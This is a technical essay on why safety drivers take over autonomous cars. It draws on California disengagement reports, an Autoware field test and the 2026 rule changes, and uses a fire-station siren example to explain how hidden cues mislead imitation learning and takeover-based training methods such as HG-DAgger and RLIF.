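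"Driver discomfort" describes what the driver felt between the cue and the takeover. A siren, a colleague's warning or a sharp bend can all cause it, but the siren calls for a microphone, the warning for a written record of known problems, and the bend for a lower speed. Zhang and colleagues assigned 1,534 of the 7,761 driver-initiated entries, or about 20%, to the test driver. They attribute driver-initiated disengagements to discomfort with the car's movement or insufficient trust. That is plausible for many of them, but a driver can also feel uncomfortable because the car has missed something real, and a category for discomfort doesn't distinguish the two.

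Lv and colleagues treat precautionary takeovers as closely related to the limits of the software. Better software would make some of them unnecessary, but it would not give the car information its sensors can't pick up, such as the fact that a school is closing early.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their categories describe shortcomings of the driving system, not root causes, because the descriptions don't support firmer conclusions. A company could avoid much of the confusion by asking the driver what they noticed and expected to happen, and having an engineer separately record whether the car had made a mistake.

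### A field test with access to the software

Readers of the California reports can't see the companies' software or logs. Seegert and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a Volkswagen van with cameras and lidar. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 rides on a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. Three rides ended before the van reached its destination. The van drove 236 km under automation in 378 minutes. A safety driver sat at the wheel, a second person monitored the software, and a remote operator could also intervene.

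People took control 30 times, or about once every 8 km. The remote operator made five of these takeovers, all when the van was stuck. The researchers traced 12 disengagements to perception, eight to planning, three to hardware and one to localisation, the system's estimate of where the van was. They attributed the other six to the safety driver.

They also gave each disengagement one of five levels of criticality:

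- **Critical safety failure:** without the intervention, an accident was highly probable.
- **Precautionary (recoverable):** the van misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered.
- **Regulatory violation:** the driver prevented a breach of traffic law that posed no immediate danger.
- **Operational deadlock:** the van had stopped safely but couldn't continue.
- **False positive intervention:** the van was driving safely and legally, and the driver intervened out of caution or discomfort.

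Seegert and colleagues call a takeover "precautionary" only when the data show that the van had driven abnormally, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word. A takeover prompted by a siren while the van was driving normally would count as a false positive.

Six of the 30 takeovers (20%) were false positives. The researchers don't give a total for the precautionary level in their text, but they describe 20 of the 30 events as belonging to other levels, so at most ten (a third) were precautionary in their sense. Both shares are rough because there were so few events. If the takeovers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the false-positive share would run from about 10% to 37%.

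An expert annotator assigned the levels after the rides by reviewing the recorded data, including the system's logs and internal state. The researchers chose not to add the drivers' comments, which reduced the risk that a driver's explanation would sway the annotator. They acknowledge that this also left out what drivers could have told them about their surroundings and other people's apparent intentions. For future studies, they suggest debriefing drivers, collecting short notes at the moment of takeover or recording audio.

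Calling these disengagements "false positives" therefore assumes that the recording contains everything relevant. Five of the six happened as the van approached an object it had detected, and one at the stop line of a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues conclude that the driver trusted the van too little, but their own results partly justify the driver's distrust. In eight of the disengagements during the same tests, the van lost track of objects that were still there, and in one case it began to accelerate into the space occupied by a bus. It also misread three red lights as green or off. A driver who had experienced some of these failures, or heard about them from a colleague, had good reason not to wait to see whether the van would brake. That knowledge is also a hidden cue, because the recording of a single approach doesn't contain it.

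Hindsight affects the labels too. In one case, the van was turning left when an oncoming car appeared from behind a bus, too late for the van to react, and the driver intervened. Seegert and colleagues attribute this to planning software that doesn't anticipate hidden vehicles. If another driver had braked earlier, suspecting a car behind the bus, and the road had turned out to be clear, the annotator would probably have called the takeover a false positive, even though that driver was responding to a hazard the software didn't account for.

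The study is still the best evidence here that hidden cues don't explain most takeovers from an immature system. The researchers, who could inspect the software, found a fault or limitation in the van in 24 of the 30 cases. In some of the 24, the driver may have reacted to a hidden cue while a fault was also present, but in most of them the fault is enough to explain the takeover.

The 80% figure is not a good estimate for a mature fleet. If developers fixed 20 of the 24 problems and drivers still made the other six takeovers, the share of takeovers without a fault in the van would rise from 20% to 60%. Drivers might relax as the van improved, so the rise could be smaller. The tests also took place on one suburban route in the daytime, and a city centre would have more sirens, gestures and blocked driveways.

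### What changed in April 2026

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that end the requirement for companies to file disengagement reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that some provisions took effect at once and others will follow over the coming months. The reports for 2024–2025 will probably be the last to cover a full year under the old system.

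In their place, companies must report system failures, hard braking, miles driven, and driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes. They must also report crashes under every type of permit. Before the change, the California DMV argued that the new measures would describe safety-related events more precisely.

According to the California State Assembly paper, a company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. The adopted text, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

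A takeover caused by a failed steering connection clearly meets this definition, but braking for a siren while everything is working does not. A car without an outside microphone isn't malfunctioning when it fails to detect a fire engine's siren. The definition is harder to apply when the software briefly loses track of a bus. One company might call that degraded performance and another an ordinary error, and they would then report different numbers for the same behaviour.

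The rule on hard braking won't show why safety drivers take over. It applies when a car in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Once a safety driver takes over, the car is no longer in autonomous mode, and slowing gently for a siren wouldn't reach the threshold anyway. Many streets with schools and blocked driveways also have lower speed limits. For events that qualify, the company has to report the type of object the car perceived as the reason for braking, not what a person perceived.

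These changes remove most precautionary takeovers from the public record. This loses little information about cues, because the old entries seldom identified them. The changes may also benefit safety drivers. Under the old system, a cautious driver could raise a company's published disengagement rate, which gave the company some reason to discourage early takeovers. Takeovers that don't involve a system failure no longer raise that rate.

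Another of the new rules could help explain a few takeovers. Local emergency officials can now send companies an electronic message that marks an area as off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. An engineer who checks an unexplained takeover against these messages might find that there was a large fire a street away, but officials are unlikely to send a message for every fire engine on its way to a call.

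### Why the reports can't supply a count

None of these analyses counts takeovers by whether the car had sensed the cause. Zhang and colleagues assign 20% of driver-initiated entries to the test driver, and the share of false positives in the Autoware tests is also 20%. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things, and neither estimates the share of takeovers caused by hidden cues. Both categories include takeovers by drivers who were just nervous. Both can also miss takeovers caused by hidden cues, because a company or an annotator may have attributed them to a fault that happened to be present. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 20%.

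A category for unclear causes doesn't identify the takeovers triggered by cues the car missed, either. Khan and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports, in which 9% had an unclear cause. But a cause can be unclear because the company described it poorly, even if the car recorded everything. And a report can list a clear cause, such as "emergency vehicle", that the car may have missed completely.

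To classify a takeover correctly, a researcher needs to know what the driver noticed and what the company's training data contains. The public reports only weakly indicate what the driver noticed, and they include nothing about the training data. Even a detailed entry such as "heard a siren to the left, couldn't see the vehicle" wouldn't show whether a microphone picked up the siren or whether the company kept the sound.

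A company could make the count itself by taking a random sample of all its safety drivers' takeovers, including those that seem trivial, and asking each driver for a spoken note immediately afterward. Reviewers would then look for the reported cue in the data the learning system receives. A recording made independently of the driving system, for instance by a separate cabin microphone, would help them check the notes about sounds. They would have to leave some cases undecided, particularly those involving glances, and report them as a separate share.

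The result would apply only to that fleet, because other companies fit different sensors and keep different data.

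## Why a takeover on a hidden cue misleads a learning system

An imitation learner can link a takeover only to something in the recorded data. If drivers brake at a junction for sirens that the data doesn't capture, the learner can estimate how often drivers brake there but can't predict on which approaches they will. More data of the same kind makes the estimated rate more precise but doesn't improve that prediction.

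### The average in the data

Let *X* be what the car records on its way to the junction, *U* the hidden cue, and *I* the event that the driver takes over. In the simplest case *U* has two values, "siren" and "no siren". Every takeover happens with one or the other, so the probability of a takeover is the sum of two parts:

P(*I* | *X*) = Σ P(*I*, *U* = *u* | *X*)

The sum runs over the values *u* that the cue can take. The probability that the cue has a certain value and the driver takes over is the probability of that value, multiplied by the probability of a takeover given that value. Substituting this into the sum gives:

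P(*I* | *X*) = Σ P(*I* | *X*, *U* = *u*) P(*U* = *u* | *X*)

The takeover rate in the data is an average of the driver's rate with a siren and the driver's rate without one, weighted by how common each situation is among approaches that look like this one. The learner has access only to this average, which many different pairs of rates could produce.

### The fire station in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test car makes 10,000 approaches to the fire-station junction, and the recordings up to the moment of any takeover look alike. A siren sounds on 2% of the approaches, or 200. The driver takes over on 95% of those, or 190. The driver also takes over on 1% of the 9,800 quiet approaches, or 98, for other reasons.

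That makes 288 takeovers, a rate of 2.88%, which matches the formula: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0288. A siren was sounding in 190 of the 288 (66%), so most of these takeovers were sensible.

A learner that copies the driver's braking rate will brake at random on 2.88% of approaches. It will brake for about 6 of the 200 sirens, and about 282 times on quiet approaches, when there is no reason to brake. Its total will be the same as the driver's, so an engineer who checks only how often the car brakes at this junction will see no difference.

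Other learners fail differently. A learner that always picks the most likely action will never brake here, because the driver doesn't brake in 97% of approaches. A learner trained on squared error to predict how hard to brake will predict the average. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s² in each takeover, the average over all approaches is about 0.09 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice.

The recordings would look the same if no siren ever sounded and a nervous driver braked on 2.88% of approaches for no reason, so the developer can't tell from these data which kind of driver the car is copying.

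### Giving takeovers extra weight

Takeovers are rare, so a developer may give each one more weight in training. Suppose takeovers make up 1.1% of the training data across every road the fleet has driven, and the developer gives them the same total weight as all other driving. Each takeover then counts about 90 times as much as an ordinary example (0.989 ÷ 0.011).

At the fire station, the 288 takeovers now carry as much weight as about 25,900 ordinary approaches, compared with 9,712 approaches without a takeover. This raises the learned takeover rate to about 73%. A car that follows this rate will brake for 73% of the sirens, but also on more than 7,100 of the 9,800 quiet approaches, where the driver braked on 98. A learner that picks the most likely action will brake on every approach.

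The same distortion affects scenes other than the fire station. In any scene where the takeover rate equals the overall 1.1%, the learned rate is exactly 50%. A developer who knows the weights can undo this by dividing the learned odds by 90, which returns the fire station's rate to 2.88%. But the corrected learner misses 97% of the sirens.

### Why takeovers look dangerous

A developer could ignore what the driver did and look at what happened next. This runs into the siren's other effect, which is to make the junction more dangerous. Suppose that with a siren sounding, the chance of a near miss is 10% if the driver leaves the car alone and 0.5% if the driver takes over. Without a siren it is 0.01% either way. Over a million approaches this gives:

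| Situation | Approaches | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Siren, takeover | 19,000 | 95 |
| Siren, no takeover | 1,000 | 100 |
| No siren, takeover | 9,800 | about 1 |
| No siren, no takeover | 970,200 | about 97 |

An analyst who doesn't know about the sirens has to add up the rows. Takeovers end in a near miss 96 times in 28,800, or 0.33% of the time. Approaches without a takeover end in one 197 times in 971,200, or 0.02%. Taking over therefore looks about 16 times as risky as leaving the car alone, even though it cuts the risk to a twentieth when a siren is sounding.

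If the data included the siren, the analyst could compare approaches with and without a takeover separately for when the siren was sounding and when it wasn't. A driver who took over on every approach would have 198 near misses per million approaches, and one who never took over would have 2,098. Takeovers therefore lower the overall risk more than tenfold, but the raw comparison makes them appear to raise it. A system that rates actions by their recorded outcomes would learn to avoid braking at the junction.

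Driving data has other confounders besides sirens. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives the driver's mood and the weather as examples of hidden variables that may affect both what the driver does and how well it turns out. A developer would like the car to brake when the driver hears a siren but not when the driver is in a bad mood, and the raw takeover rate combines takeovers from both causes.

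### What a car that can't hear should do

Suppose the developer learns all these probabilities but fits no microphone. The car still can't detect which approaches have a siren, so it has to treat them all alike. Let *c* be the expected loss from slowing down once, through delay and the risk of a rear-end collision, and let *L* be the loss that slowing down prevents when there is a siren. Slowing down every time adds a loss of *c* per approach and prevents an average loss of 0.02 × *L*, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is less than 2% of *L*.

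Slowing down at random on a share *q* of approaches gains *q* × (0.02*L* − *c*). This is largest when *q* is either 0 or 1, so either never slowing or always slowing is at least as good as any random mixture, including the 2.88% rate that the learner copied from the driver.

A driver who hears the siren should slow down whenever *c* is less than *L*. If *c* is a tenth of *L*, for example, the driver should brake for sirens, but a car that can't detect them should carry on. Imitating the driver more closely wouldn't help the car in that case, because the driver's behaviour only makes sense with the ability to hear sirens.

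Braking for a siren lowers the chance of a near miss by 9.5 percentage points, so always slowing is worthwhile if one near miss is at least 526 times as bad as one needless slowdown (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.095)). People could reasonably disagree about whether it is. A real car can also slow slightly, which is much less disruptive than braking hard and may avoid a good part of the harm, so doing this at every fire station may be worthwhile even where full braking is not.

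Some evidence from simulation supports fitting the teacher to what the learner can see. Researchers often train driving models in the CARLA simulator to copy an "expert" program that reads every object's position directly from the simulator. This expert brakes for vehicles that the learner's cameras can't see, much as a safety driver brakes for a siren. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) made the expert ignore road users and traffic lights outside the learner's view, and drive more cautiously near visible hazards and in poor visibility.

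With the same amount of data and the same model, the learner's driving score on a set of 36 long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions. On a benchmark of 220 short routes, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The expert became a better teacher even though its own driving performance stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert's visibility and caution together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from hiding what the learner couldn't see. A developer can restrict a program in this way, but no company should ask a safety driver to ignore sirens.

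### False substitutes

The recordings in the example all looked alike, but real recordings differ in thousands of details. A learner will use any detail that helps it predict the driver's braking.

Some of these details are useful. Suppose another driver pulls over on 60% of the approaches with a siren and on 0.5% of the others. That happens on 169 of the 10,000 approaches, and 120 of those have a siren. The safety driver takes over on about 68% of the approaches where someone pulls over, and on fewer than 2% of the rest. A learner that copies these two rates will brake for about 41% of the sirens instead of 3%. This pattern will also hold in the next town, because the siren causes people to pull over.

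A false substitute is a detail that accompanies the cue in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a planner that learns to slow down near a particular building facade, because drivers in the logs often slowed down there, while it ignores the road user who is the real reason to brake. In the fire station example, the facade would be a row of tall red doors. Slowing down near them has some basis, since sirens are more common there. But the doors look the same whether or not a siren is sounding, and similar doors in another town may belong to a warehouse.

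In the best-known example, described in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a learner's camera view includes the car's own brake indicator on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the human brakes, so the learner brakes when the light is on and ignores the pedestrian ahead. It predicts the recorded driver well but fails when the light isn't available. A learner that couldn't see the light would have had to rely on the pedestrian to predict braking. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports this sort of error in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and stresses the odd result that more information can make a learner perform worse.

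In takeover clips, the car's own motion plays a role similar to the light's. Suppose the driver brakes for four seconds and the clip has 20 frames per second. A model that repeats the previous frame's action gets 79 of the 80 braking frames right. It misses only the first, which is the only frame where it needed information about the siren. *CausalVAD* (2026) notes that relying on the car's own history can give excellent results in open-loop tests, which compare a planner's output with the recording without letting the planner drive.

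A neighbouring car's behaviour can also mislead a learner. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses recordings of motorway traffic, with an expert driver who watches the tail light of the car in front. One learner was given only the front car's speed, and another was also told whether the car on the left was braking. The first reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, at a distance of 0.0018, while the second was at a distance of 0.2937. In this set-up, the tail light and the weather both affect the left-hand car's braking, and the weather also affects the outcome. The extra input did harm because it mixes up the two influences.

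Despite this result, the car that pulls over for a siren may still be a useful clue. At the fire station, nothing else in the data reveals the siren, so even an imperfect trace of it can be better than none. In the motorway test, the front car's speed was already enough for a perfect imitation, and adding the neighbour spoiled it. A developer still has to check why the other car's behaviour goes with the driver's braking.

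Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots to navigate mazes in a hidden wind. The expert knew which way its body was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. While the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that left it out, and sometimes better. When the wind changed, all four standard methods dropped to 0% success in the medium-sized maze, while simple copying without the compass succeeded 78% of the time and the expert 88%.

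The collapse was less clear in the hardest task, in which a simulated humanoid walked through a large maze during hidden tremors. Instead of a compass, its learner had a vibration sensor that the tremors disturbed. The expert succeeded only 7% of the time, and simple copying with the sensor managed 5%. The researchers also gave the successful learners a correct diagram of what causes what, which a driving company may not have. But the warning about testing still applies. If a developer tests on recordings set aside from the same streets, the red doors will predict braking as well as they did in training, and the mistake will appear only when the car drives somewhere else.

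*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* argues that if a coincidence holds everywhere in the training data, no statistics from those data can distinguish it from a cause. It proposes comparing what a planner relies on with what physics suggests should matter. This check would probably catch reliance on the red doors. It might also flag reliance on a car that has pulled over on the far side of the road, because the car is in nobody's way, even though it is the best sign of a siren that the cameras can record.

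Driving models that use language may have the same problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether their better driving comes from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language. Such a model might explain the fire-station takeover as caution near a junction, which sounds sensible but omits the siren.

### When copying can still match the driver

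Imitation can sometimes succeed despite a hidden cue. Researchers in causal imitation learning, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to decide what a learner can safely copy, have identified conditions under which it does. They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can find, from the recorded data alone, a way of acting that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's. This has to hold for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram. The learner doesn't have to take the same action as the expert on each occasion.

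Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim illustrate the problem using drone footage of traffic. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which drivers also watch. In a simplified version, the recorded situation and the tail light can each be 0 or 1, and the right action is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The driver sees both and always scores 1. The light is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the situation, so the driver appears to choose at random in the recordings, which omit the light. A learner that copies this behavior perfectly also chooses at random, and scores 0.5 on average.

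The condition for success is called the π-backdoor criterion. It is tested on the causal diagram after deleting the arrows leading out of the action, so that the action no longer affects anything. The criterion is met if, once the learner knows the values of some set of recorded variables, the expert's action gives no further information about the outcome. The learner should then copy how the expert acts given those variables and ignore the rest. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success.

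The fire-station takeover fails this test. Even if braking had no effect on near misses, the driver's braking would still be strong evidence of danger, because it raises the probability of a siren from 2% to 66%, and sirens accompany fire engines. Nothing in the recording accounts for this link between braking and danger.

Suppose the driver brakes on hearing a siren in a film that a passenger is watching. The car doesn't record the sound, but the film has no connection with traffic at the junction, so the braking isn't evidence of danger there. A learner that brakes at random at the same rate as the driver will have the same distribution of outcomes. Copying the driver's average braking rate is therefore harmless when the hidden cue has no bearing on the outcome, but those are also the cases where the takeover was least useful.

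Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also show that when this general guarantee fails, a learner can sometimes still match the expert's outcomes if the actual probabilities allow it. This is true of the fire station if only near misses count. A car that brakes at random on 95% of all approaches will have 293 near misses per million, the same number as the driver. But it will brake 33 times as often, so it won't match the driver if delay also counts. To find the 95% figure, the developer would also have to know how braking changes the risk, and an estimate of that from the confounded data would be wrong.

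### A horn and a series of actions

Kumor and colleagues extend the condition to drivers who make several decisions in a row. In their example, a driver reacts to a horn that the car doesn't record. The horn depends entirely on what the cars in front, behind and to the side are doing. A learner whose cameras cover all three can work out when the horn would have sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its score falls from 1 to 0.5, whatever it does.

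The recording must therefore contain everything relevant that caused the sound, even if it doesn't contain the sound itself. A siren can meet this condition on a long, straight road, where the rear camera shows the fire engine coming up behind. At the fire station, a building hides the engine, so the car is in the same position as the learner without the side camera.

Kumor and colleagues prove that a learner making a series of decisions can get an early action wrong and still match the expert, as long as its later actions remove any effect of the error on the outcome. Suppose the safety driver hears the siren and slows down 80 metres before the junction, while the car carries on at 50 km/h. If the fire engine comes into view when the car is 40 metres away, the car can still avoid the collision, as the driver did, because it needs about 30 metres to stop. If the building hides the engine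 until the car is 15 metres away, no later action can make up for the missed siren.

This also depends on which outcomes the developer counts. Hard braking at 40 metres prevents the collision with the fire engine but is worse for passengers and for the driver behind, so if the developer includes comfort, the later action does not fully cancel the earlier one.

A developer can't establish any of this by checking one decision at a time against the original diagram. Kumor and colleagues construct a two-action case that satisfies an older, step-by-step version of the backdoor condition, yet no learner can score more than 0.5 in it. Their version works backwards from the last action, and each check assumes that the learner, not the expert, makes all later decisions.

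### Situations in which the cue doesn't matter

A cue may matter to a driver in some circumstances but not in others. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give the example of a learner that can't see the speed limit. It copies an average of the expert's speeds, which may be too fast for a winding road and slow enough to cause a jam on a motorway. In heavy traffic, the expert drives as fast as the traffic allows, whatever the limit, so the learner can copy the expert without knowing the limit.

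The siren doesn't always change what the driver does. If the car is queued at a red light and the siren comes from the crossing road, the driver stays put with or without it, so a learner that copies the driver does the right thing. When the road to the junction is clear, the driver brakes if there is a siren and otherwise drives on. Copying fails in that case because the car's sensors don't detect the siren.

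Jamshidi and colleagues prove that imitation can succeed overall only if it is possible in every such situation, so it still fails for the junction as a whole. Their result is useful in a more limited way, because a developer could let the car copy drivers in the queue and use another method to decide how it should approach a clear crossing, such as weighing the drawbacks of always slowing down.

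Someone has to know which situations these are, and the car has to record which one it is in. Jamshidi and colleagues point out that data alone can reveal only some of these relations. Checking a complicated diagram is also much harder than in the basic case, where one simple test of the diagram is enough. They prove that the version with varying situations is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method for solving every instance is known.

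### What the recent past reveals

The car's recording of the previous few seconds may contain traces of the siren. Pedestrians may have turned their heads, or a bus may have stayed at its stop with its indicator on. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, study how much a learner can gain from such a history.

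A hidden cue that the expert observes is different from a disturbance that nobody observes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, calls the first privileged information and the second confounding noise. A siren that the driver hears but the vehicle's sensors miss is privileged information. A gust of wind that pushes the car sideways would be noise, and the learner should not treat the resulting swerve as the driver's choice.

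Without the cue, the best the learner can do is average the driver's action over the values the cue might have, given everything recorded so far. This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with the whole history in place of the present scene. The more the learner can infer about the siren from the history, the closer the average comes to the driver's action. If it can infer nothing, it is back at 2.88%.

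Shao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learner's total performance can fall short of the expert's:

shortfall ≤ *T*² × (*c* × *ε* × *ν* + 2*δ*)

*T* is the number of decisions, and *δ* measures how wrong the learner's estimate of the cue can be, given the history. The other three terms concern the noise. *ε* is the error left after training, *ν* grows as the older part of the history becomes a weaker guide to the recent part, and *c* measures how sensitive the noise is to small shifts. If the history reveals the cue completely, *δ* is zero. More training can reduce *ε* but not *δ*.

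When a siren starts in an empty street, the history contains no sign of it, so the learner's estimate stays at 2% when the true value is 100%, an error of 0.98. In a busy street, where a siren has been sounding for ten seconds and several drivers have moved aside, the error may be small. The formula shows which factors matter but can't predict how well a real car would do. Over 100 decisions, even a *δ* of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 200, but if each decision is worth between zero and one point, the learner can't lose more than 100.

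Experiments by Shao and colleagues show that a history can also go out of date. In a simulation of airline ticket pricing, the expert knew about changes in demand that were missing from the data, and demand shifted about every 30 steps. Their method came closest to the expert when the noise lasted a single step. With noise that lasted 20 steps, it had to rely on information at least 20 steps old and did little better than a method that ignored demand altogether. A siren may start and stop within 15 seconds, so only the last few seconds of history are likely to help.

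In these tests, a standard learner given the history performed about as badly as one that saw only the present, and both came close to acting at random. The proposed method did better, but it assumes, among other things, that the noise adds to the expert's action and dies away after a known number of steps. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a developer generally can't verify that number from data.

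### When the ambulance comes into view

The car's cameras may detect the source of the siren a little later, for example if an ambulance turns into the street three seconds after the safety driver would have braked. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of situation, in which the expert knows a hidden fact that stays the same throughout an episode and the learner can gradually discover it.

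They found that the result depends on whose actions the learner trained on. A learner that trains only on recordings of the expert can start repeating its own earlier action regardless of new evidence, which they call latching. The expert knew the hidden fact, so the past actions in the recordings were good evidence about it. When the learner drives, it still treats its own past actions as if they were the expert's.

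The fire-station numbers show how this could happen with an ambulance. Before the approach, the probability of a siren is 2%. In the recordings, a driver who hasn't braked by a certain point has almost certainly heard nothing, so the probability falls to 0.1%. When the car drives itself, it hasn't braked by that point because it can't detect sirens, but a learner trained on the recordings treats this as evidence that there is no siren. Suppose a blue light then flickers on a wall, which is 50 times as likely with a siren as without one. This should raise the probability from 2% to about 50%, but the learner starts from 0.1% and reaches only about 5%, so the car keeps driving.

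Swamy and colleagues demonstrated latching with a simple game in which one of five options is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows the correct option, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each choice. In one setting, the learner trained on recordings picked an option at random and stuck to it for 2,000 rounds, so it was right about a fifth of the time. A learner that took into account that it had made the earlier choices itself matched the expert. Small changes in the reliability of the feedback or the expert could make the first learner fail where it had succeeded, which would make the problem hard to predict in a real system.

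Another test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the speed from the start, and the learner found out at step 200. All the learners improved at that point, especially those that had practised on their own and had an expert correct them. The learner trained only on recordings did worse when it was given the last five steps of history.

A learner can use late evidence if it trains on situations that its own driving leads to, with a human or a simulator showing what it should have done there. Takeovers partly meet this condition, because the car was driving itself until the safety driver stepped in.

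The siren meets some of the other conditions. It usually lasts for the whole approach, so it is roughly constant, as the theory requires. But the guarantee concerns average performance over a long episode, where a few early mistakes barely affect the average, and it is weaker when those mistakes are hard to correct. On the road, an early mistake can cause a collision. Swamy and colleagues' result therefore applies well if the ambulance appears while the car still has room to stop, but hardly at all if it appears as the car enters the junction.

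An ambulance that drives through the junction five seconds after the takeover appears too late for the car to use, but an engineer who sees it in the clip can mark the takeover as justified and stop the learning system from attributing the takeover to the red doors.

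## What training on takeover data does with these events

Methods for training a driving model on takeovers differ mainly in what the developer assumes about a takeover. The developer may assume that the driver's action was the right one to copy, that the car had made a mistake, or only that the driver's action was better than what the car was about to do. Models have improved under each assumption. But each assumption leads to a different error at the fire station, where the driver brakes for a siren that the car never records.

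### Copying the driver's correction

A model that learns only from recordings of good human driving gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A small steering error takes the car somewhere the human never went, where the next error is often larger. An older method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the model do some of the driving during data collection and records what a human would have done in the situations it gets into. At each moment, a weighted random choice determines whether the human or the model controls the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argued in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people steer worse under this arrangement because it feels like a delay in the controls.

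Their "human-gated" version works as follows:

1. Engineers train a first model on ordinary human driving.
2. The model drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over and keeps full control until the car is safe again.
3. The software stores what the car observed and what the human did, but only for the time when the human was in control.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new model and repeat the process.

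In Kelly and colleagues' notation, the human acts on the full state of the world, *x*, while the model receives only an observation of it, *O*(*x*). Each training example pairs *O*(*x*) with an action the human chose from *x*, so the action may depend on cues missing from the observation. The paper acknowledges that a human has many channels of information that the model lacks, but its method does not correct for this.

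Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger model had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left it six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little on-road data to give these results much statistical weight. The model's inputs included the car's position in the lane and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane, so there was no obvious cue that a driver could use but the model lacked.

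At the fire station, step 3 does the most damage. In the earlier example, the driver took over on 288 of 10,000 approaches. All 288 takeovers go into the training data, but the other 9,712 approaches add nothing because the model was driving. Suppose the original recordings of human driving include 100 trips through the junction, and the driver braked on three of them. After one round, 291 of the 388 examples of an empty crossing (75%) show braking. This has much the same effect as deliberately giving takeovers extra weight.

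Later rounds of training may undo some of this. If the new model brakes on a quiet approach, the driver may take over to keep the car moving, which adds an example of driving on. The training data then contains contradictory examples with the same input, and nothing in that input indicates which one applies.

HG-DAgger also estimates where the model is unreliable. The engineers train several networks and measure how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. They record the doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of the values to set a threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times lower when the car started below the threshold than above it. A takeover for a siren would probably happen at low doubt, since the networks would agree on how to drive through an empty junction. Enough of these takeovers would lower the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues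 show that a lower threshold marks safe stretches of road as risky.

Researchers still use versions of the method. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) applies it to several robots that share a model, with a filter meant to reduce the influence of hesitant or abrupt actions around the switch to human control. Copying corrections can work very well. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), fine-tuning on the periods of human control raised a robot's average success on four tasks from 69% to 84.5%. The training data was 50 episodes per task, each with only about two to five seconds of human control. Robot handling tasks presumably involve few cues that the robot can't sense, such as sirens, so this result is better evidence that corrections are useful than that hidden cues are harmless.

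### Treating the takeover as a penalty

A driver who brakes hard just before a crash has noticed a real problem but hasn't shown the better way to handle it, which is to avoid getting into that position. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore ignores the quality of the correction and trains on the fact that someone intervened. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that bring more reward over time. The step just before an intervention earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0.

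The system also counts future penalties, reduced by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. The value of a situation is therefore roughly:

value = −Σ *γ*^*k* × P(takeover after *k* more steps)

With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover that is sure to happen in three seconds gives a value of about −0.74. For an approach to the fire station, where the chance of a takeover is 2.88%, the value is about −0.02. The formula doesn't include the reason for the takeover, so takeovers prompted by a siren, a near miss or boredom lower the value equally.

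What the car learns depends on whether its behaviour changes the chance of a takeover. If the driver would take over for a siren even when the car was already slowing, slowing doesn't help the car avoid the takeover penalty. Training then gives the junction a low value whatever the car does, and a system that chose its own routes might learn to avoid the street.

A car that slows on every approach avoids all 190 siren takeovers, if drivers who hear a siren let it slow. But on the 9,800 quiet approaches, some drivers will get irritated and take over to speed up. Every takeover carries the same penalty, whether the driver is avoiding a possible collision with a fire engine or is just impatient. Always slowing therefore lowers the total penalty unless it provokes extra takeovers on more than about 1.9% of the quiet approaches (190 ÷ 9,800).

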